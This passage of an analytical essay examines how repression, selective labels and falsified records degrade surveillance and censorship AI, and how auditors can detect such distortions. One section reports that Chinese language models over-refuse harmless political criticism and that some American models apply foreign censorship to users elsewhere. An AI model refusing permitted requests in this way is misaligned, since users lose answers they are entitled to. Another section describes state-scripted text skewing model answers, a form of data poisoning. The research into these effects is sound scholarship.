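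Even when a system is automated, someone still controls the database. Officials in Zhengzhou, for example, could override the automated health codes. In Washington, the inspector general found that the police records system lacked basic controls over who could change data, and several staff said that a report's classification could change without the knowledge of the officer who wrote it. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that companies selling surveillance systems may add errors of their own by overstating how reliable their products are.

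Sensors also leave interpretation to officials. According to Human Rights Watch, IJOP could flag a household for unusual electricity use without any judgement by the local official. The app then sent him to find out why, and he chose an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances or building work. The meter reading might be accurate, but the recorded reason would be whatever he selected.

Automatic pollution monitors avoid this difficulty because they measure the pollutant itself, but no instrument measures extremism or criminal intent. A model meant to detect either one from meter readings and camera logs must be trained on examples of people who had it, and those examples come from officials' decisions about whom to detain.

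## Does repression weaken its own AI?

Software that detects hostile intent has to learn from examples, and people who fear their government provide few honest ones. Writers disagree about how much this hampers repressive governments. In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari argued in *The Atlantic* that AI could turn the main handicap of 20th-century dictatorships, their concentration of information and power, into a "decisive advantage". In his account, rulers would collect vast amounts of data on what people say and do, then use machine learning to work out what people want and manipulate those desires.

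The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace disagreed in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). They doubted that machine learning could solve the political problem of officials distorting figures to protect their careers. They also expected biased feedback loops to be worse in autocracies, where fewer people can complain in public and get them corrected. Farrell later called these "plausibility claims". Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, independently reached a similar conclusion and ran an experiment to test it.

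### Yang's argument

Yang set out the five-step argument in a 2023 paper, "The Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

1. Punishment makes people censor themselves or state views they don't hold.
2. The speech they hold back is what a detector of dissent needs to learn from.
3. The detector therefore gets less accurate as repression increases.
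4. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the same speech is missing from it.
5. The loss is largest in a crisis, when people say what they think and the detector meets speech it has hardly seen.

In a hypothetical example, a platform wants to delete complaints about a city's hospitals. It scores each post by the share of past posts with the same phrase that turned out to be complaints, and deletes any post that scores above 25 percent. Then the police arrest several people who wrote that hospitals were turning patients away.

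| Phrase | Complaints a month | Harmless posts a month | Share that are complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No beds", before the arrests | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| "Long queue", before the arrests | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| "No beds", after the arrests | 40 | 600 | 6% |
| "Long queue", after the arrests | 160 | 800 | 17% |

Before the arrests, the platform deletes posts with "no beds" and leaves up those with "long queue". After it retrains on the later posts, it deletes neither. Lowering the cut-off to 10 percent makes things worse, because the platform then deletes grumbling about queues and leaves up "no beds", the more serious complaint. Collecting ten months of the later posts would not help, because "no beds" would appear in 400 complaints and 6,000 harmless posts, so complaints would still make up 6 percent of the posts with that phrase. If an epidemic fills the wards and 4,000 people post "no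 beds" in a week, the detector will let all of their posts through.

Posts from a country where nobody fears arrest could fix this. Adding 600 foreign posts that contain "no beds", half of them complaints, raises the share of complaints to 27 percent, and the platform starts deleting posts with that phrase again. Yang also concluded that the free world can help a censor's AI.

### The experiment with Weibo posts

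To test the argument, Yang used posts that people had written fairly freely. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, these were 10 million Chinese social media posts from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it. Farrell identifies the platform as Weibo, which resembles Twitter. To judge what a censor would object to, Yang scored the posts with a sensitivity model that a Chinese social media company used. He then simulated what would happen if users held back or falsified the posts the model would flag.

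The detector got worse as the simulated repression increased, and training it on more posts from the same censored source barely improved it. It did worst in a simulated crisis, when users stopped censoring themselves. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter made it significantly more accurate, though still far less accurate, according to Pluralistic, than a model trained on the full set of uncensored posts. Yang's abstracts give the direction of these effects but not their size. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a later version of the paper, keeps all five steps.

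I think the experiment is good evidence that the mechanism works, but weaker evidence about how much it matters in China. Yang simulated the self-censorship, so the size of the loss depends on how he assumed people would behave. The posts from early 2020 were also written with some fear, since their writers had lived with censorship for years. And the company's model was a product of censorship, so the experiment could not count dissent that the model missed.

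### Do people stop writing?

The argument that repression weakens its own AI depends on people no longer writing, because deletion alone doesn't deprive a censor of data. A platform that deletes a post can keep a copy, and the deletion labels the post as unacceptable. Heavy deletion therefore gives the platform more training examples as long as people keep writing. They stop if they are afraid, or if they expect the software to block their posts anyway.

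*How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) reports a survey of 523 Chinese social media users in which 90.4 percent admitted to some self-censorship, more often on politically sensitive topics. This supports the first step, although the figure doesn't distinguish people who softened one post last year from people who gave up writing about politics.

Which posts disappear matters as much as how many. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models a person who weighs the wish to speak against the chance and severity of punishment. The model predicts that people in heavily monitored countries will mostly voice low levels of dissent, because the authorities punish small infractions lightly and are less likely to notice them. The hospital example fits this pattern, since only the talk of queues survived and the talk of beds disappeared.

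Censors can also avoid frightening people. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes censorship by friction, which makes some content slow or tedious to reach instead of banning it. Users notice friction less than threats, and someone who doesn't know the platform is hiding her posts has no reason to change what she writes. A government that relies on friction should therefore lose less information than one that relies on arrests.

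### Two encyclopedias

An earlier study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), used text shaped by real censorship. It compared Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, with Baidu Baike, a Chinese site with about 16 times as many entries. Baike reviews each edit before publishing it and requires editors to register their real names. For sensitive pages, it accepts only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement" of 1989, the site returned an error.

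Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings built from Baidu Baike and Chinese-language Wikipedia. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, here 300, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Developers often download ready-made embeddings and build other software on them. Yang and Roberts measured whether political words lay closer to words for stability and prosperity or to words for chaos and decline. Compared with the Wikipedia embeddings, the Baike embeddings placed words for freedom 0.62 standard deviations nearer to chaos, words for collective action 0.66 standard deviations nearer to chaos, and words for the Communist Party 1.05 standard deviations nearer to stability.

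The researchers then trained pairs of classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative. Both classifiers in a pair learned from the same labelled headlines and differed only in their embeddings, which came from either Baike or Wikipedia. The test headlines all contained political words. In the last two columns, a negative figure means that the Baike version scored those headlines less favourably than the Wikipedia version did.

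| Type of classifier | Accuracy, Baike | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Gap on collective action | Gap on people the Party praises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 76.8% | 76.3% | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Support vector machine | 77.1% | 76.7% | −0.07 | +0.06 |
| TextCNN | 82.8% | 81.6% | −0.05 | +0.06 |

All three classifiers were slightly more accurate overall with embeddings from the censored encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, than with embeddings from Wikipedia, perhaps because Baike is so much larger. But on particular subjects, the Baike embeddings led to errors that leaned one way. For example, people labelled the headline "Communist Tyranny: The Truth about Chinese Involvement in the Korean War" negative. The simplest classifier also labelled it negative with Wikipedia embeddings, but positive with Baike embeddings. A censor using the Baike version to find hostile headlines would have missed this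 one.

Yang and Roberts also found signs of missing speech on Baike. Of 18 people the Party denounces, two-thirds had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baike, even though Wikipedia is smaller. The embeddings for these people showed no consistent slant, probably because Baike contained so little about them. But the two sites also differ in their editors and size, and Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of censorship.

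### Ten threats in a million people

Some errors would remain even if everyone spoke honestly. Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold for acting on the score. A lower threshold catches more innocent people, and a higher one misses more real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

Their example resembles screening a million prison calls, but real threats are much rarer, at ten in a million people. A system that correctly classifies 99 percent of threats and 99 percent of innocent people will probably flag all ten threats, along with about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand will be a threat.

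Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better technology can't remove the dilemma. That is right in principle, but how many more threats the police miss for each false alarm they avoid depends heavily on the model. The table compares their 99 percent model, as the police raise the threshold, with one that gets 80 percent of each group right at its balanced setting. It assumes that the scores of threats and of everyone else follow two bell curves of the same width.

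| Innocent people flagged | Threats caught out of 10, 99% model | Threats caught out of 10, 80% model |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 10 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 0.2 |

With the better model, the police could cut the false alarms from 10,000 to 100 and still catch eight of the ten, but with the weaker model, any threshold that produces a manageable number of alarms misses almost all of them. Even the weaker model has an AUC of about 0.88, higher than Blattner and Nelson found for the credit scores of American mortgage applicants with long files. So the dilemma is severe if models that predict dissent are no better than good credit models, and I expect them to be worse, since dissidents are rarer than defaulters and try harder to hide.

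Governments can also have people check the alerts. At ten minutes each, 10,000 alerts would take one official about ten months. A single scan of China's 1.4 billion people would produce 14 million alerts and occupy about 1,200 officials for a year, which a large state could easily manage. If each day's scan flagged that many new people, checking them would take nearly 300,000 officials. Checking helps only if the officials can find out something that the model didn't already use.

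The harm false alarms do depends on how the government acts on them and how people react. Anastasopoulos and Lian predict "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control, provokes a backlash and abruptly loosens. Their main example is China's zero-COVID policy. After nearly three years of strict controls, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper in November 2022, and on December 7 the government announced a sweeping relaxation.

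PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that the protests grew over months despite heavy online censorship, which fits Yang's claim that detectors fail in a crisis. The protesters' blank sheets also contained no words for software to detect. But the government had economic reasons to relax the controls, which were aimed at a virus. A government that will detain people on weak suspicion, as in Xinjiang, can tolerate many more false alarms.

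### Faces, movements and payments

People can change what they say much more easily than they can change their faces. Facial recognition also has reliable labels, because an identity card links a photograph to a name. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can confirm someone's identity when the state already has a suspect. In 2019, for example, the Moscow metro's cameras identified Nikolay Glukhin after he had demonstrated alone. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that this had violated his privacy.

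*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that such systems help a government. It links local unrest in China to government purchases of facial-recognition AI, using data that, according to ScienceBlog, covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts. Local police and other agencies bought more of the technology after unrest in their area. Because protests are more likely in good weather, the paper used weather to estimate the technology's effect. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

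The companies that won the contracts also benefited. They later developed more new software, both for the government and for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Beraja and colleagues found no detectable harm to companies without contracts. They conclude that AI can entrench the regime, and that the regime's spending on political control stimulates further innovation.

This is a serious objection to any broad claim that repression weakens AI, because spending on repression funded better facial recognition products. It doesn't refute Yang's argument, which concerns speech. The study also doesn't show that the cameras predicted anything, since people may stay at home because they expect the police to identify them afterwards. And because the count of unrest relies on news reports, part of the measured drop could come from journalists covering fewer protests.

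Movements and payments are easier to hide or fake than faces, but harder than opinions. Faking a payment costs money, and a payment usually leaves a record with both the buyer and the seller. People can use cash or leave their phones at home, and protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras. Someone who does none of this will leave an accurate record of where he went and what he bought, but that record won't show whether he plans to protest.

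Accurate detection doesn't guarantee obedience either. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to find women who broke its dress code. Cameras can easily detect a bare head, yet many women kept defying the rule. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived through extreme violence, not technology.

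### Control through fear

A government may not need accurate predictions if people believe that it has them. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any moment. People who think an algorithm may be scanning their posts will censor themselves even if it is not running. That gives rulers a "dictator's dividend" of obedience beyond what their monitoring could enforce.

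If Yang is right, the better the bluff works, the less people write and the less the government's software can learn about them. A ruler who mainly wants to avoid protests this year may be happy with that result, but one who wants to know which policies are making people angry has lost a source of information.

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the bluff to collapse once people see the system fail, as when officials in Henan turned depositors' health codes red. They cite research showing that people who have watched an algorithm make mistakes become less willing to defer to it. But that research is about whether people take an algorithm's advice. Someone who learns that police software flags innocent people has little reason to feel safer, since an unpredictable system can frighten people as much as an accurate one. I therefore find the argument for the dividend more convincing than the prediction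 that the bluff will collapse.

In an essay on AI and permanent dictatorship, the political scientist Rory Truex quotes the worry that today's autocracies depend on human officers, who have limits on what they will do, and that AI enforcers would have no such limits. Misreading public opinion might then be less dangerous for a ruler, who would no longer need officers' cooperation.

### Language models need fewer local examples

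Yang's detectors learned mainly from a platform's own posts. A large language model learns from much of the open web, including uncensored discussion of subjects that Chinese platforms forbid. A user can then tell it in ordinary words what to look for. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that such models could identify political dissent after seeing only a few samples. This undermines the second step of Yang's argument, since the missing speech no longer has to come from the people the government has silenced.

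In an essay for IGCC, a University of California research institute on global conflict, Yang likewise pointed out that censors can collect subversive text from countries without internet censorship. According to a 2026 Carnegie Endowment commentary, foreign text only partly fills the gap because people in China use different coded expressions. For example, if they started calling a banned protest "the picnic", censors could not learn the meaning from foreign websites until someone explained it there.

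In 2025 TechCrunch reported that a security researcher had found a dataset on an unsecured server. The dataset, with entries as recent as December 2024, contained instructions telling an unnamed language model to judge whether content touched on sensitive political or social topics. The China Media Project (2025) interpreted the same files as part of an older business, in which analysts monitor public opinion for officials and now use AI to do it. Nobody has established who built the system, and the files don't show how accurate it was.

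In *AI-tocracy*, an unrelated paper with the same main title, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) tested an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells. Its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They argue that the system's main strength is profiling users and categorising information on a large scale, which complements other kinds of control. The difference might reflect the missing speech that Yang describes. It could equally arise because human censors follow instructions that change from week to week, which no model could learn from old posts.

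Much censorship doesn't need a trained detector. According to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, Chinese platforms generally use lists of forbidden keywords and act on any post that contains one. A keyword list doesn't become less accurate when people stay silent, but it catches only words that a censor has already thought of.

The clearest evidence of what Chinese models can recognise is what they refuse to write. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community, whose models anyone can download. Each model received the same political request, changing only whether it concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when it concerned China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express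 opinions, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

This matches earlier research on human censors in China, who tolerated much criticism of the government but suppressed posts that could bring people together. So the models do seem to distinguish what the state fears from what it merely dislikes. But they also refused some harmless criticism, although Liu and colleagues found that they could tell criticism from coordination. A likely reason is that developers risk punishment for letting too much through but face little penalty for blocking too much. If so, the errors come from where developers set the threshold for refusal rather than from the models' inability to be selective.

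The strictest models were not the hardest to get around, so over-blocking did not make the controls robust either. The test measured how models respond to their own users, not how well they find dissent in other people's posts. Still, a model that can tell a complaint from a call to assemble in a user's request can probably do so in a post.

Language models don't solve the problem of learning what the public thinks. Suppose a tenth of the people angry about hospitals dare to say so. A detector that found every complaint would still count only a tenth of the angry people. Foreign text can teach a model to recognise anger, but it can't show how many residents of a city are silently angry. I therefore think Yang's argument is now much weaker for censorship, where the task is to recognise what people write, but still mostly holds for measuring opinion.

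### How state media reaches models abroad

A government's control over text can also affect models it doesn't own. Yang and Roberts (2023) argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that uncensored data from democracies can improve repressive AI, while censorship and propaganda can influence AI built in democracies. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested the second claim in six linked studies, published in *Nature* as *State media control influences large language models* (2026).

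Researchers started with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Some were newspaper stories written to a government script, and others came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The researchers then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia.

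Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched the state's wording ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of all matches came from known government or news sites. Most came from other websites that repeated the wording, so a developer could not remove them by blocking official sources.

Commercial companies don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in the models. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state's articles. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

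The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text, on Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy. Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect.

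The researchers next asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that had nothing to do with China, their judgments split about evenly. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked.

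The last study covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. This is a correlation, and people in those countries may write more favourably about the government for reasons other than state control. Waight and colleagues concede that each of their results could have an innocent explanation, and that their extra training only approximates how companies train commercial models. The Llama experiment makes the causal claim plausible, and I find the six studies persuasive together, but the size of the effect on commercial models is unknown.

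State restrictions may also influence foreign models through what the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, calls "censorship-by-proxy". According to a report by the Board, described in Fortune (2026), American models sometimes behaved as though authoritarian countries' political restrictions applied to users elsewhere.

The findings on state media also make foreign data a less reliable remedy for censors. Yang's detector improved when he added posts from Twitter, where Chinese users could write more freely. A government that instead downloaded a general collection of Chinese web text would collect some copies of its own articles from other people's websites. The output of a model trained on that collection might suggest that the public agrees with the government, partly because the model had learned the government's wording from pages that looked independent.

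## Why ordinary testing misses the damage

If a government trains a model on web text full of its own articles and tests it on a held-back portion of that text, the model will probably do well, because the test text repeats the same articles. Developers test most predictive models this way, but the method works only if the data is accurate.

Suppose a benefits agency has files on 1,000 people, of whom 100 are cheating. Investigators have caught 50 of the cheats, and the files list the other 50 as honest. Model A flags exactly the 50 recorded cheats, and Model B flags all 100.

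| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the files | 100% | 95% |
| Flags that look wrong in the files | 0 | 50 |
| True accuracy | 95% | 100% |
| Real cheats found | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The agency will choose Model A, which misses half the cheats. A larger test set won't change that choice, because half the cheats will be missing from it too.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, warn that biased labels can easily go unnoticed when the training and test data share the bias. Using seven standard datasets, they changed some of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the training data but left the test data alone. The false labels made the models much less fair, while removing most of the group from the training data made little difference. The researchers could detect the damage only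 because they had unaltered data to test against, which an agency doesn't have if its files were wrong from the start.

### When more information makes a model worse

Developers often add inputs to a model and keep those that improve its test score. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that an extra input can improve a model's predictions of the recorded outcome while worsening its predictions of the true outcome.

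Suppose police arrested two shoplifters, Adam and Ben, twice each last year. Police catch half of all thefts where Adam lives and a tenth where Ben lives, so Adam probably stole about 4 times and Ben about 20. Shoplifters in both places average 12 thefts a year, and individual rates tend to drift back towards the average. If each man moves halfway to the average, Adam will steal 8 times next year and Ben 16. Police will then arrest Adam about 4 times and Ben once or twice.

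A model given only the past arrests will rate the two men equally. If the developer adds their neighbourhoods, it will rate Adam as much riskier. Its test score will improve because the new rating predicts arrests better, even though it is wrong about theft.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues looked for this effect in 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county. They had to simulate later offending because nobody records it. In simulations where people arrested in heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age and arrest history, leaving out whether the arrest took place in such a district improved predictions of offending. Leaving it out made predictions worse if those people offended sufficiently more.

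The researchers ran a test without simulated outcomes on a health dataset, a synthetic copy of real patient records. They trained two models to predict medical spending, one with 128 inputs and one with 150, and checked how many seriously ill patients each one found. The model with 128 inputs found more, regardless of how many patients the programme could take.

### Scores that pile up below a threshold

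Some distortions leave patterns in the records that an auditor can find without knowing the true values. When what happens to someone depends on whether a number crosses a threshold, people have a reason to push it just across. Incomes, speeds and poverty scores are usually distributed fairly smoothly, so a cluster of cases on the favourable side of a threshold, with a gap on the other side, suggests falsification.

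In Colombia's Census of the Poor, urban families who scored 47 or less out of 100 qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied its records on about 18 million people, collected between 1994 and 2003. The central government gave local officials the scoring formula sometime after July 1997. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew in later years. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores, so whoever cheated had mostly changed the answers and let the software calculate the total.

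Scores can also pile up below a cutoff without anyone falsifying data, if people really cut their hours to stay under an income limit. Camacho and Conover therefore calculated the same score from national household surveys, where a low score brought no benefits, and found no drop at the cutoff of 47. They also checked whether officials had become better at finding poor families, but the share of interviews done in poorer neighbourhoods had hardly changed. The drop was larger in towns with closer mayoral elections, which suggests that politicians were behind some of it.

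Police officers in Florida evidently write down lower speeds than they measured on some speeding tickets. *Police Discretion and Public Safety* (Gonçalves and Mello, 2023) reports that nearly a third of speeding tickets there are for exactly 9 miles per hour over the limit, just below the point where the fine rises by $75. Fewer than 1 percent are for 8 or 10 over. Drivers who know the fines might choose to drive at 9 over, but that would not explain why officers who patrol the same roads on the same shifts differ a great deal in how many such tickets they write.

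Officers record lower speeds more often for some drivers than for others. According to Econofact's *Is there evidence of racial disparities in traffic stops in Florida?* (2021), 34 percent of white drivers' tickets were for 9 mph over the limit, compared with 25 percent of minority drivers' tickets. *A Few Bad Apples* (Goncalves and Mello, 2021) estimated from such differences that 42 percent of officers discriminate. A model trained on the recorded speeds would underestimate how much white drivers speed.

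### Copied answers and invented numbers

When an official spreads false scores well below the threshold, the scores don't pile up at it. One Colombian municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. Their records listed different neighbourhoods but the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and one person had entered all the data.

Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people in such cases by looking for towns and months in which unusually many families had matching answers. Of these people, 91 percent were interviewed after 1997, and 97 percent scored below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in a national survey. Copies like these suggest that collectors falsified the answers, because families in different neighbourhoods could hardly have coordinated them.

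Duplicates are much weaker evidence in opinion surveys. In *Don't Get Duped*, Kuriakose and Robbins analysed more than 1,000 public survey datasets. They found that in nearly one in five widely used international surveys, over 5 percent of interviews were exact or near copies of another interview. Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) replied in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* that ordinary features of a survey, such as the number of questions and answer options, can produce many matches. Ten yes-or-no questions allow only 1,024 different sets of answers, so a survey of 2,000 people must contain duplicates.

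Matching interviews can also reflect real agreement, and Pew Research Center (2016) warned that deleting them could remove that agreement from the data. Fear can produce matches too, as in the town where everyone rated the mayor a "9".

Auditors can also check first digits. In many collections of figures, the share of numbers that start with the digit *d* follows Benford's law, log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is 30.1 percent for 1 and 4.6 percent for 9. People who make up numbers often spread the first digits too evenly.

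The first-digit test needs a lot of data. If a tenth of a police force's figures are invented, with evenly spread first digits, the share of all figures starting with 1 falls only from 30.1 to 28.2 percent. An auditor would need more than 2,000 figures for that drop to be twice the typical chance variation.

Benford's law also applies only to some data. It suits figures that range from tens to millions, such as town populations, but not ages, motorway speeds or a poverty score from 0 to 100. *Digital Analysis of Crime Statistics* found that American national and state crime totals fit the law, but that figures for murder, rape and robbery fit less well. A poor fit can have innocent causes, such as a narrow range of counts, so this isn't evidence that anyone fabricated the murder figures.

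The digit test can miss omissions and copies. If every district leaves out a third of its crimes, all the totals shrink by a third, and totals that followed Benford's law will still follow it. Kuriakose and Robbins point out that a copied interview also passes, because its numbers came from a real person.

Matching two files on the same events is a more direct test. The Connecticut governor's office's *Governor Lamont Commissions Independent Review of Falsified Reporting of Traffic Records* (2023) summarises an audit of the records that state police submit for racial profiling checks. Troopers had over-reported at least 26,000 records between 2014 and 2021, or 3.2 percent, and left out at least 16,000 between 2015 and 2021, or 2.4 percent. Bad software or poor training could cause such mismatches. The ACLU of Connecticut, a civil liberties group, objected that these causes would affect all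 troops and races about equally, whereas the surplus records were mostly of white drivers and the missing ones mostly of Black and brown drivers.

### Breaks when a rule changes

A sudden change in the data just after a new rule or threat suggests that people reacted to it. The drop above Colombia's threshold of 47 is one example. Before officials had the formula, the difference between the two sides was close to zero.

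Camacho and Conover found another kind of break in the number of interviews, which jumped before mayoral elections between 1994 and 1997. Many people then believed that an interview was enough to qualify them for benefits, so mayors had a reason to hold interviews shortly before an election. The answers may all have been true, but the break was in whom officials recorded and when, which makes it a form of selection.

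A new definition, new software or better training can also cause a break in the data, as when English police forces began to record more of the violence that victims reported. A comparison group helps narrow down the cause. Suppose an agency starts sharing addresses with immigration officers in April, and weekly claims fall from 200 to 150 among immigrants and from 800 to 760 among everyone else. Claims fell 25 percent among immigrants and 5 percent among everyone else. Something that affected everyone, such as the end of winter, might explain a 5 percent fall in both groups. The other 20 points among immigrants need another explanation, which could be fear or emigration.

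The auditor should also choose the date and the method before looking at the data. Otherwise a single unusual week can make a break appear or hide a real one, as the dispute over 911 calls in Milwaukee showed. Fear that spreads slowly by word of mouth may not cause a visible break.

### Error rates in heavily and lightly watched groups

Auditors often compare a model's errors between groups, and a large gap can be a sign of selection. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents, of whom 100 sell stolen goods. Police have arrested 80 of the sellers in the heavily watched district and 20 in the lightly watched one. A model that flagged all 200 sellers and nobody else would be perfect. According to the arrest records, though, 20 of its 100 flags would be wrong in the heavily watched district and 80 of its 100 in the lightly watched one.

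The files would be identical if the second district had only 20 sellers and the model had wrongly flagged 80 honest people. An auditor who assumed this and adjusted the model to equalise the errors would make a perfect model worse.

Equal error rates aren't reassuring either, because a model that reproduced the arrest records would appear error-free in both districts. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) argues more generally that bias in recorded outcomes carries over into fairness measures calculated from them.

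Ceccon and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no outside data. It compares how well a model separates favourable from unfavourable cases in each group, on the theory that false labels make one group harder to sort. When they falsified labels, the measure rose in nearly all their datasets. It barely moved in COMPAS, which records whether people in the American justice system were arrested again and is the dataset most like a police file. They also say it may be impossible to tell biased data from real differences between groups, and they give no threshold for when the measure is too high.

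### Drift after deployment

Once a model is in use, its developers can track its inputs, its scores and how often its predictions come true. If people start to stage or hide things, these figures should drift soon after people learn what the model rewards.

Suppose that 5 percent of a lender's applicants with a score of 700 used to default, and a year after the lender publishes its formula, 9 percent do. Applicants may be gaming the score, or there may be a recession. To help tell which, the lender can group applicants by what their scores depend on. Gaming should raise defaults mostly among people who scored well because of things that are easy to fake, such as the number of texts they send. A recession should raise defaults more widely, unless it hits those same people hardest.

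Drift is hard to see when the model determines whose outcomes are observed. In the example of North and South, monitoring the patrols' success rate would have shown nothing unusual while the record grew more skewed.

Retraining can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a lender that publishes a model, sees applicants adapt to it and learns outcomes only for those it accepts. The lender should look for a model that is still the best choice after people have adapted to it, but repeatedly retraining on accepted applicants alone can produce models arbitrarily far from that one.

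### Strict and lenient caseworkers

Comparing strict and lenient caseworkers gives a partial test for selective labels. Suppose an agency randomly assigns claimants with missing documents to two caseworkers, one strict and one lenient. If the missing-at-random assumption holds, both should find the same breach rate among claimants with the same recorded facts.

| | Lenient caseworker | Strict caseworker |
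|---|---|---|
| Claimants assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Investigated | 200 | 600 |
| Found in breach | 80 (40%) | 150 (25%) |

The rates differ, so the caseworkers are probably acting on something that isn't in the file. If the strict caseworker would have investigated everyone the lenient one did, the 400 extra investigations found about 70 extra breaches, a rate of 17.5 percent. The 400 people the strict caseworker left alone probably break the rules no more often than that. The true rate would then be between 15 and 22 percent, but a model trained on all 800 investigations under the missing-at-random assumption would estimate 29 percent.

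Innocent causes can produce the same gap. The lenient caseworker may read files more closely and find breaches that the strict one overlooks, or the agency may send harder cases to one of them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows how to use differences between decision-makers when training a model, provided that those differences exist and cases are assigned at random. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual on such comparisons, adds that the assignment must affect the outcome only through the decision.

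Gonçalves and Mello applied this idea to Florida's highway officers, some of whom nearly always discount speeding tickets while others never do. Drivers aren't assigned to officers at random, so the researchers first checked that strict officers did not stop drivers with worse records than lenient officers did on the same roads and shifts. They then estimated that, if every driver had received a discount, those who were actually fined in full would have reoffended about 15 percent more often than the others, even among drivers with similar recorded traits. The officers had apparently noticed differences between drivers that the tickets didn't record.

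Raising the fine by $125 also lowered a driver's chance of a new traffic offence in the next year by 1.6 percentage points. A model trained on the drivers' later records would partly learn which officer had stopped each driver. Reoffending was measured by new tickets, so the measure also depended on the police.

### What an auditor needs to see

No single file supports all these checks.

| Access | What the auditor can do with it |
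|---|---|
| Training data, with dates and the names or codes of whoever entered them | Look for piles, copies and breaks |
| Collection rules, including how staff chose whom to check and when the rules changed | Correct for selection, and tell a new definition from a cover-up |
| The model | Change one fact about a person and see how the score moves |
| Outcomes, including for people the model cleared | Measure errors and drift, and compare caseworkers |

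Outsiders rarely get this much access. Lighthouse Reports sent requests to governments across Europe, and after nearly two years only Rotterdam had provided a working model, but it had not provided the outcomes.

In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers describes similar trouble in the United States. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, asked agencies about Fraudcaster, a tool for detecting benefit fraud. Many never answered. Some sent contracts that required the vendor to supply validation tests, but when the group asked for the results, agencies refused to share them or called them proprietary.

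In Michigan, a fraud-detection system for unemployment benefits had a 93 percent error rate and wrongly denied tens of thousands of people their payments. Ten years after its launch, a lawyer for some of the claimants still did not know whether he had seen the actual algorithm. In 2021, more than 30 state legislators sponsored a bill to require an independent audit of the code, but the bill died in committee.

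### What EU law requires

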